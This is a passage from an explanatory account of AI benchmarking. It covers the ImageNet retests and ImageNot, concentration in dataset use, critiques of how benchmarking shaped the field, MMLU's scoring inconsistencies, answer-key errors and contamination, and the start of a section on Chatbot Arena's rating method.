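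They thought it more likely that the new pictures were harder. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they made three test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled. The first used the pictures that the most workers had selected, 93 per cent of workers on average, and programs scored 2 points higher than on the original set. The second used only pictures that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, with an average of 85 per cent, and programs scored 3 points lower than on the original. The third, the main version in the table above, matched the workers' choices on the original pictures as closely as possible, with an average of 73 per cent, and scores fell by 12 points. The 14-point gap between the easiest and hardest versions was about as large as the range of scores across nearly all the neural networks built since AlexNet.

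The fall was puzzling because workers had chosen the original pictures 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the new ones, so by that measure the new set should have been no harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues offered an explanation in 2020. With only about ten workers per picture, luck affects the count. Suppose seven out of ten workers choose a picture from the original set and seven out of ten choose one straight from a Flickr search. The original picture has already passed one round of voting, while the Flickr picture comes from a pool full of bad ones, so it is more likely to be a poor picture that got generous workers by chance. Matching the counts therefore let in pictures that were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, they could account for all but 3.6 points of the fall.

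Recht and colleagues also sketched how scores can drop while the order holds. Give each program a skill s, and suppose the difficulty of the pictures in a test set varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. Then:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Take two programs with skills of 1 and 0.5, and a test set with μ = 0 and σ = 1. They score 76 and 64 per cent. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 64 and 50. Both scores fall, but the order can't change because the model describes each program's ability with a single number. Recht and colleagues offer this only as a simple model, and it is easy to think of a case it doesn't fit. Heron, the letter-sorting program that relied on subject lines, was better than Finch on one town's letters and worse on another's,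 so one skill number for each program couldn't describe both results.

### Nine architectures on unrelated pictures

The new test set came from the same website and had the same categories, and the programs had learnt from the same training pictures. Perhaps the order held only because so little had changed. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set out to change as much as they could. They compared architectures, the designs of networks before training, by training each one from scratch on a new dataset.

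ImageNot matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but none of the categories are the same. Salaudeen and Hardt took the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They used a language model to find captions that resembled each category's definition in WordNet, and kept the accompanying pictures. Nobody checked whether the pictures matched their captions. A program trained to identify which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97 per cent of the time.

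They chose nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. Since they knew which ranking to expect, they might have kept adjusting a disappointing network until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same number of training runs, fixed in advance, and widened the range of settings only if a network failed to learn at all.

The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet and from roughly 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot, so the best architecture classified about one and a half times as many pictures correctly as AlexNet on each dataset. ImageNet was still better for training networks to be adapted to other tasks.

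Random labelling errors lower scores but tend to preserve rankings, which may explain why careless labels did not do more damage. If 30 per cent of a test set's labels are wrong at random, a program that recognises 80 per cent of the pictures will score about 56 per cent, since it gets credit only where the label is right, and one that recognises 70 per cent will score about 49. The gap shrinks, but the better program still ranks higher. Errors that are not random could reverse the order, for instance if one program had learnt the same mistakes that appear in the captions.

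All nine architectures in the experiment were well known because they had already succeeded on ImageNet. A design that did badly on ImageNet in 2014, and that its inventor then dropped, might have done well on ImageNot, but the experiment could not detect this. All nine are also neural networks, and both datasets involve naming an object in a picture from the web. The result is strong evidence that ImageNet's peculiar pictures did not determine which of the famous designs performed best, but much weaker evidence about ideas that never became famous.

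### When a ranking carries over

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through rankings, because the order of models carries over between datasets to a surprising degree. He agrees that accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets, and he accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, spread biases and depend on badly paid work. On his view, a ranking can hold on new data even when a claim about a model's capability fails. For example, ResNet still beat VGG on new pictures, although it no longer recognised 78 per cent of objects.

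This depends on conditions that ImageNet happened to meet. Nearly all its entrants trained on the same pictures, so a better score meant a better method. Hardt warns that this no longer holds for language models, whose developers choose their own training text, and that rankings which combine many tasks are also less stable. Image recognition has had the same problem. *LOVM* (2023) found that the order of programs trained on captioned pictures changed so much from one dataset to the next that the ImageNet ranking was a poor guide to which would do best.

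For the ranking to hold, the new dataset also has to be large enough and of a similar kind. In earlier work that Salaudeen and Hardt discuss, Simon Kornblith and colleagues retrained ImageNet architectures on a range of other image datasets. Architectures that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the other datasets too, but on some small, older ones the order only partly held.

Rankings also become less reliable as programs approach the limit of what the labels can measure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the test pictures and allowed several labels where several were right. ImageNet scores correlated closely with scores on the new labels among the weaker half of the programs, but less closely among the best. Some programs agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did, so some of the errors ImageNet still counted were mistakes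 in its own labels.

A company can use a ranking to choose which program to try first, but not to decide whether that program can sort customers' photographs without supervision. For that, it needs an accuracy figure from its own photographs, because the published figure may be far off. When researchers photographed household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, the accuracy of programs trained on ImageNet fell by 40 to 45 percentage points.

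### A few datasets from a few institutions

If rankings carry over so well, it might not matter much that everyone uses the same few datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use had become from 2015 to 2020 in 133 research communities, each working on a task such as face recognition. The data came from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded which papers used which datasets.

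Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one. For n datasets, where dataset i has x_i uses and the average is x̄, they calculated:

G = ( sum of |x_i − x_j| over all ordered pairs ) / ( 2n² x̄ ), multiplied by n / (n − 1)

The last factor corrects for small samples. Suppose a community uses four datasets, one of them seven times and the others once each. The differences add up to 36, and 2n²x̄ is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80, which gives 0.45. Multiplying by 4/3 brings it to 0.60, the median for research communities in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the figure had risen by about 0.11 in five years, after allowing for the size and age of each community. Communities working on language showed a smaller rise, or none, depending on the statistical model.

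Datasets from just twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Researchers were making plenty of new datasets, but others seldom used them. In a typical computer vision community, around 72 per cent of papers used a dataset made for some other task, compared with 27 per cent in a typical language community. Only about 7 per cent of papers on generating images used data collected for that purpose.

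Koch and colleagues note that some concentration is healthy, because researchers have to work with a benchmark for a while before they can agree that it measures progress, and few institutions can afford to label a million pictures. They add that the website was edited by volunteers and incomplete. But the more widely a dataset is used, the more research its faults affect. Two of the eight most used face recognition datasets have since been withdrawn, one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, over serious ethical violations. A stable ranking does not protect against such faults, because a field can rank its programs correctly on a set of faces that leaves out much of the population.

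### Did benchmarking narrow AI research?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking led the field to concentrate on a single method, which is a separate matter from its concentration on a few datasets. They searched archives and interviewed 45 people, including officials who had set up the DARPA contests. They also counted how often different methods appeared in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

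They distinguish two ways a field can judge its work. In organic evaluation, researchers read and review one another's papers, and over the years cite some and forget others. No one is in charge, and people weigh many qualities, such as whether a method is simple, inexpensive, original or easy to explain. In formal evaluation, an organiser chooses a task and a measure, which produce a number that anyone can read at once. Most sciences use both. For example, biologists may take a decade to accept a theory of how a bacterium behaves, but a drug based on that theory has to pass a trial.

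AI research, in their account, came to rely almost entirely on the formal kind. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the 2026 version of their study, calls the relation between benchmarking and deep learning a symbiosis. The argument goes in a circle:

1. Benchmarks reward accuracy and little else.
2. Large neural networks become more accurate with more data and computing power, and other methods could not exploit graphics cards as well.
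3. Nobody can easily explain how a large network reaches its answers, so reviewers have little to judge except its score.
4. Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks even more, which favours large networks again.

An exchange at a 2017 conference illustrates the third step. Benjamin Recht, who later worked on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and Ali Rahimi accepted a prize for an old paper and compared deep learning to alchemy. They recalled that reviewers had once made them prove what their methods could do. LeCun was furious and replied that rejecting better-performing methods for lack of theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them elsewhere.

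The counts of papers support part of the thesis. The number of papers on deep learning began to grow rapidly in 2013, the year after AlexNet's win, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson's statement that the other methods "effectively faded away" is true only of their share of papers. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000 and one method stays at 100, that method's share falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

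The timing counts against any claim that benchmarks alone were responsible. Researchers had competed on benchmarks for 25 years before AlexNet, while decision trees, support vector machines and several other methods flourished side by side. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and say that these methods were about equally accurate on the small datasets and slow computers of the day, so researchers could still choose among them for other reasons. The difference in 2012 was a larger supply of data and computing power. Google and Facebook had plenty of both, and soon hired many of the field's leaders. The effect of benchmarks is hard to separate from the effect of these companies' money, and there is no second AI field that developed without benchmarks to use as a comparison.

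The rival explanation is that deep learning worked better. AlexNet won by more than 10 points, and similar networks soon took over speech recognition and translation. ImageNot makes it unlikely that the later designs owed their gains to quirks of ImageNet. The computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson adds, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), that there had been a stigma around deep learning, and that acceptance might have taken many more years without striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. Most researchers had turned away from neural networks by the 2000s and changed their minds because of a benchmark score, which is a strong point against treating organic evaluation as the more open-minded kind.

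But Koch and Peterson do not deny that deep learning was more accurate. They object that accuracy was the only merit that counted, when methods that needed less electricity or fewer examples, or that a doctor could follow, might also have deserved support. The two sides disagree about whether those methods would have been worth a similar investment. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that nobody can observe discoveries that were never made. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be useful. Their best example is neural networks, which looked weaker than support vector machines on the benchmarks of around 2000 and survived because a few researchers persisted. This supports their case for protecting unfashionable work, but it also shows that an idea could come back under benchmarking once it had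 the computers it needed.

Other sciences offer a rough comparison. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine-learning methods across disciplines, found that deep learning is centred in computer science, while medicine has kept using logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Medical researchers often want to know how much something like smoking raises the risk of a disease. Logistic regression estimates this, whereas a neural network might only predict who will fall ill. This fits Koch and Peterson's view that how a field judges results affects which methods survive in it. But medicine also tends to have smaller datasets, which would favour the simpler method anyway. And since 2015, the use of logistic regression has not kept pace with the growth of research even in the health sciences, where progress isn't judged by leaderboards.

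## MMLU and examinations for language models

Unlike most entrants to the ImageNet contest, developers of language models choose their own training data, often without disclosing it. They then test their models on the same examination. One of the most influential between 2022 and 2024 was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding).

MMLU has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), when models were reaching human level on new language tests within about a year. Students collected the questions from free sources online, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, got 43.9 per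 cent right, and the smaller versions did no better than guessing.

People hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 per cent on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8 per cent, without having experts take the test. Where they could, they used the score that puts a candidate in the top 5 per cent on the real examination, and they made an educated guess for the other subjects.

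### From question to score

One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the right answer is B, 76.

To put this question to a model, a testing program builds a prompt that opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about high school mathematics. Five other questions follow, each with its answer, and then comes the question about the list, ending with the word "Answer:". The five examples, which testers call shots, show the model what kind of text should come next. MMLU is usually given in this "5-shot" form.

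A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The tester therefore needs a rule for turning probabilities into an answer. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "B", 0.20 to "A", 0.05 each to "C" and "D", and 0.35 to "There", which might begin a sentence such as "There are 76". In 2023 three widely used programs would have marked this model differently:

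- The original program from Hendrycks's team compares only the four letters. B has the highest probability, so the model gets the mark.
- HELM, a program from Stanford University, takes the text the model would actually write. That is "There", so the model gets no mark.
- The Harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compares whole answers, letter and text together. If the model gives "75" a probability of 0.9 after "A", but gives "76" only 0.5 after "B", then A gets 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and B gets 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. The program picks A, and the model gets no mark.

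### One model with three scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download, ran a leaderboard that included MMLU. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face staff ran eight models through all three programs and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

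| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The standard error of these scores is about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain a fall from 63.6 to 48.8. The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B first under the Harness and third under the other two programs. The Harness lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weak ones. GPT-NeoX-20B seemed to be guessing under the original program but scored well above the level of guessing under the Harness.

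A model's score can also depend on how the correct answers are distributed among the letters. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, counted how often each letter was correct in each MMLU subject. In college chemistry, D is correct for 41 of the 100 questions, so a model that always chose D would score 41 per cent without knowing any chemistry.

Volunteers rewrote the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began testing every model again. In a discussion on Hugging Face's website, one user pointed to yet another program, which gave Falcon-40B only 49 per cent. A reply called that program incorrect because it departed from the original. Nothing about Falcon could have shown which rule was right, so people settled the matter by convention, much as Donald MacKenzie had found with missile tests. The convention was enough to make the scores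 comparable, but it did not make the original rule the best one. The original program looks only at four letters, so it can give a mark to a model that would have written something else.

Developers kept using their own methods to obtain the scores they reported. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models with standard prompts. Most results were close to the published ones, but GPT-4's score fell from 86.4 to 82.4 per cent and Claude 2.1's from 78.5 to 73.5. They also criticised Google's comparison of its Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Google obtained Gemini Ultra's 90.04 per cent, just above the estimate for experts, by having the model reason through each question many times and taking the most common answer when enough attempts agreed. GPT-4's 86.4 came from the ordinary 5-shot test, on which Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 and so ranked below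 GPT-4.

Using the same prompt for every model does not fully solve the problem. Claude 3 answered the standard prompt in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang told it to reply with a single letter. This kept them from testing whether Claude 3 could guess the expected format, but it also gave Claude 3 help that the other models did not have.

### Errors in the answer key

All these programs compare a model's answer with the same answer key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14 experts rechecked 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and found faults in more than 9 per cent of them. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 per cent of the questions in the whole test, or about 900, are faulty.

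Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. In about a third of the sample, the answer marked correct was wrong. One answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In college chemistry, a program that copied questions from their sources had sometimes turned the last line of a question into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere.

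Gema and colleagues report that such errors change rankings. Llama 3.1 405B was 16th in virology on the original questions and joint first on the sound ones. This change in rank is weaker evidence than the change in scores, because the second ranking covers only ten models and only 43 virology questions were sound, so just three questions separated the best model from the worst. Most of these models got fewer than 61 per cent of the original virology questions right and between 86 and 93 per cent of the sound ones, so much of their apparent weakness in virology came from errors in the answer key.

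In professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues think this may be a sign of memorization, since knowledge alone should not lead a model to choose a wrong answer that the key marks as correct. The law result can also be explained without memorization. Some of the law questions are faulty because they don't specify that American law applies, and a model that assumed it did would still match the key.

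### Looking for questions a model has already seen

MMLU's questions came from the web and were posted there again with their answers, so they could easily end up in training text. Developers can check for this contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from several benchmarks. The check searched for identical stretches of text and near-duplicates, and also compared meaning. An exact search alone would miss a question about a list from 25 to 100 if someone had changed the list to run from 30 to 90.

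Outsiders can't check how much of a test was in a model's training data without access to that data. Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models come with no public figures on this overlap, and they want developers to publish them.

Outsiders can look for signs in a model's answers that it has memorised test questions. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in each of several MMLU questions and asked models to fill the gap. GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option word for word 57 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one, so this is good evidence that the model had seen the questions before. It does not show how much that exposure raised the model's score.

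Another approach is to write new questions and see how far scores fall. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 88 per cent on MMLU but 73.4 per cent on MMLU-CF, a version designed to be free of contamination. The blog attributes the gap to the model having seen the MMLU questions before, but the new questions may also be harder, as the new photographs were when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set. To separate the two causes, a tester would need a model that could not have seen either set.

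### Practice on the type of test

A model can also improve by training on similar questions without seeing any from the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not consider it cheating. A developer who wants a model to answer questions has good reason to train it on questions and answers. But models get different amounts of this training, which distorts comparisons between them.

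They tested 56 open models and compared those trained before November 2023 with newer ones. Since models generally improve with more computing power, they fitted an equation that allows for it:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

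Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same preparation. For MMLU, this was a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, and the newer models' lead disappeared. The researchers also compared fine-tuned older models with the same models before fine-tuning, and found a gap much like the one between newer and older models.

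Their best evidence that contamination was not the main cause comes from two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers usually score these by the probability a model gives to the text of each answer, without lettered options. Scored this way, the newer models had no advantage. When the same questions appeared in MMLU's format, with options A to D, the newer models pulled ahead. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were apparently better at multiple choice. This resembles the score inflation that Daniel Koretz and his colleagues found in schools, where pupils did worse on the same material in an unfamiliar format.

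The result does not mean that models stopped improving, because developers also kept using more computing power, and the equation removes that gain.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether preparing models equally would also make their rankings carry over from one test to another, as rankings had with ImageNet. For each of 24 benchmarks, which did not include MMLU, they fine-tuned 61 models on the benchmark's training questions before testing them on it.

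They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average tau was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs of models. With equal preparation it rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

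The results also bear on what the tests measure. Psychologists expect two tests of the same ability to agree closely (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities to agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' results before preparation, the two mathematics tests clearly failed these checks, agreeing less with each other (0.55) than with tests of common sense (0.64). After preparation, the mathematics tests agreed much better with each other (0.84) than with the tests of common sense (0.72).

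The method needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and access to the model's inner workings, which some companies don't allow. Zhang and colleagues had the resources to test only fairly small models. They also note that the method measures a model's potential after adaptation. A customer who will use a model as it comes still needs its score before adaptation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a way to prepare models without a set of training questions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward:

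1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then answers each test question many times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the model is rewarded for matching it. The answer key plays no part.

Wang and Heckel applied this to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. Those researchers had reported that the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. Most of that lead disappeared after all the models had gone through the two steps. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from greater familiarity with the test.

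A model that practises on the test questions may only be learning the test. To check, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half the questions and scored them on the other half, and the results were almost the same. Two doubts remain. The 27-point gap comes from published scores, which different laboratories may have obtained in different ways. Step 2 is also a kind of training in reasoning, so it may give the basic model the same skill that fine-tuning gave the others. Even then, the skill must have been easy for the model to learn, since nobody supplied the answers. One family of fine-tuned models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead. It had learnt from the written reasoning of a stronger model, which suggests that some training does add ability.

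### Whether 57 subjects make a general ability

Even if a tester has dealt with prompts, errors, contamination and practice, a high MMLU score shows only that a model answers these questions well. People often take it to show general knowledge or intelligence, which is a much larger claim.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticize claims of this kind in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. One room holds carrots, another holds things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that "general" benchmarks are assembled the same way, from whatever data is easy to get, without any theory of the ability they are meant to measure. They accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks such as transcribing speech,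 where people can check whether the test resembles the job.

Their examples are ImageNet and GLUE, an earlier language test, but the argument fits MMLU well. Hendrycks and colleagues put some subjects in a group called "Other" partly because they could not find thousands of free questions on them. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) leaves one subject, "miscellaneous", out of its statistical analysis because the questions in that subject have too little in common.

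The number of questions available also determines how much each subject counts toward the overall score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Law therefore counts nearly six times as much as chemistry, although no one decided that it was that much more important. If one model beats another by 10 points in law, loses by 10 points in chemistry and ties on everything else, it scores about a point higher overall.

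Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for signs that the total mixes different abilities. They used item response theory, which examination boards use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Paquin and Jain fitted this formula to the answers of 1,000 open models, then tried a version with separate abilities for scientific and other subjects. The second version predicted answers better, so the two abilities are not identical, but the correlation between them was 0.965, close to the maximum of 1.

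Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts and is a poor guide for anyone who needs a model that reasons. Their evidence is thin. Of the 50 best models overall, 11 were not among the 50 best in science, but about as many dropped out when Paquin and Jain replaced the science subjects with the same number of randomly chosen subjects. A single score fairly summarizes how most of these models do on MMLU, but correlations within the test can't show whether MMLU covers what people mean by general ability.

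MMLU is not unusual in this respect. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, and many tried to measure something with a disputed definition, such as reasoning. One benchmark they discuss reuses questions from a mathematics competition. Because the competition forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model could do well on them but fail with larger numbers.

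In Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, a researcher states an inference, lists the conditions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, a researcher might infer from a higher score on MMLU's medical questions that one model knows more medicine than another. This inference requires that neither model had seen the questions, that both had similar practice at multiple choice, that the answer key is correct and that the questions cover medicine. If there is evidence only for the last two conditions, the researcher can say that the higher-scoring model picked more correct answers in this format, but not that it knows more medicine.

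### Human examinations and IQ tests

Many of MMLU's questions come from examinations for people, which affects what a score can mean. A medical licensing examination cannot test everything a doctor does, so it samples knowledge and relies on the fact that people with that knowledge usually have other skills that come with years of training.

A language model may be able to recite a rule without being able to apply it. GPT-3 could complete the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, "Parentheses Exponents Multiplication Division Addition Subtraction", but it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A teacher could reasonably expect a pupil who recites the rule to get that sum right. Models have since become far better at arithmetic, but the example shows why an examination that works for people needs checking before anyone relies on it for a machine.

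Sühr and colleagues make this the basis of their case against using human tests on models. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it was dead. Their technical requirement is measurement invariance. In a simple model of a test, a person's answer to question i is:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

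The answer to a test question depends on the trait being measured, such as intelligence or extraversion, as well as a baseline for that question and some noise. Test designers use many people's answers to estimate each question's baseline and how strongly its answer depends on the trait. If these values are different for language models, a person and a model with the same total score may have little in common.

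Total scores on personality tests can easily mislead. The tests often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one. A model that gives the same answer to every statement will therefore score near the middle of the scale, as many people do. Some researchers have taken such scores as evidence of a human-like personality.

IQ tests have met many of the same objections as benchmarks and are still in use. Psychologists disagree about what intelligence is, and the tests are collections of rather artificial puzzles. But they have two advantages over MMLU. Their designers calibrated the questions on large samples of people, and researchers have compared the scores with later results at school and work. People who do well on one kind of puzzle also tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this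 to a general factor of intelligence.

A common factor similar to the one found in people also appears in models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a single factor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in scores across 24 benchmarks, and 86 per cent after equal preparation. The factor rose with the computing power used in training, so it may largely reflect a model's size and how much text it has learnt from. The factors in people and models need not be the same thing.

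The reply to this criticism is that a score can be useful even if no one knows what it measures. SAT scores, for example, predict grades at selective universities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes this approach to models. It rates questions on 18 scales of what they demand, such as knowledge or reasoning, and builds a profile of each model from the questions the model gets right. These profiles predicted whether a model would answer new questions correctly, including ones from other benchmarks.

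This is a good answer to the claim that scores are meaningless. It does not meet the objection about human traits, because predicting a model's answers to more questions is quite different from predicting how it will treat patients. Universities could check SAT scores against four years of grades, and a hospital that wants to rely on MMLU similarly needs results from its own cases. Calibrating a test on models instead of people is also difficult because many models are copies of one another or closely related. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models represented 50 combinations of family and size.

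### MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam in 2026

MMLU no longer separates the best models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gave this and signs of contamination in some newer models as reasons for dropping MMLU from a new version of the leaderboard in 2024. MMLU's faulty questions make the last few points even less informative, because a model can gain some of those points only by matching mistakes in the answer key.

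GPQA, published in 2023, has questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a search engine. Specialists in the right field got about 65 per cent, and skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent after half an hour or more with full use of the web. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. By the end of 2025 the leading models were above 90 per cent on the set of 198 questions that developers usually report. A score of 92 per cent on that set has a standard error of 1.9 points, so by late 2026 GPQA, too, is of little use for telling which of the top models is best.

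Humanity's Last Exam, which Dan Hendrycks again helped create, appeared in January 2025 with about 3,000 questions from specialists around the world. Its creators cut it to 2,500 later that year. Early models scored below 10 per cent. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5 per cent without outside tools, and models have become much more capable since.

It is unclear how high a score a perfect candidate could get. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the answer in the key. A mismatch could mean that the model was wrong or that the key was, so the procedure favoured questions with bad keys. Reviewers checked the questions afterwards, but in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

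### Secure examinations for models

Because many of these problems come from public questions and in-house testing, some researchers want to test models the way exam boards test pupils. Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues proposed in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) that an independent body keep a bank of secret questions, run every model under supervision, replace the questions regularly and publish the old ones later. NIST's plan to withhold its test data from developers would do part of this.

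Having one examiner test every model with the same program would make testing more even, and would have prevented both the confusion over LLaMA-65B and the comparison between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. It would also reduce contamination, though keeping questions secret is harder than in a school exam. Many models run only on their developer's computers, so the examiner has to send the questions there. To protect the test, the examiner must rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions, obtain a copy of the model, or use each question only once.

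Replacing the questions makes it hard to tell whether a change in scores reflects the test-takers or the paper. School boards solve this problem with secret anchor questions. Examiners of language models can also give the new paper to old models, which, unlike pupils, stay the same from year to year, provided the developer has kept them. If several old models score about 6 points lower on the new paper than on the old one, the new paper is probably about 6 points harder.

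Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Gema and colleagues found the errors in MMLU because anyone could read the questions. If the answer key were secret, a model might lose marks for years on questions it had answered correctly. Publishing old exam papers after a delay lets outsiders check them, but only after people have used the scores.

Supervision would not stop developers from learning the format at the first sitting and then training their models for it, as schools prepared students for Koretz's Test B. An examiner could vary the format or, as Zhang and colleagues did, give every model the same preparation before the test. Giving the same preparation would require developers to let the examiner train their models as well as question them.

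## Chatbot Arena and ranking by public votes

Even a secure examination needs an answer key, but many requests people make of chatbots, such as "help me tell my landlord I'm moving out", have no single right answer. In 2023, university researchers, most of them at Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public write the questions and decide which answer is better, so no key is needed. The operators later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena.

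A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and gets answers from two language models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation can't influence it. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the first nine months, and found that the votes agreed well with those of experts.

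### From votes to a rating

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, allows for this. It gives each language model a single rating R and assumes that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64 per cent. The 400 is a convention borrowed from chess, and it makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. That analysis of the site's votes counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out votes for "both are bad".

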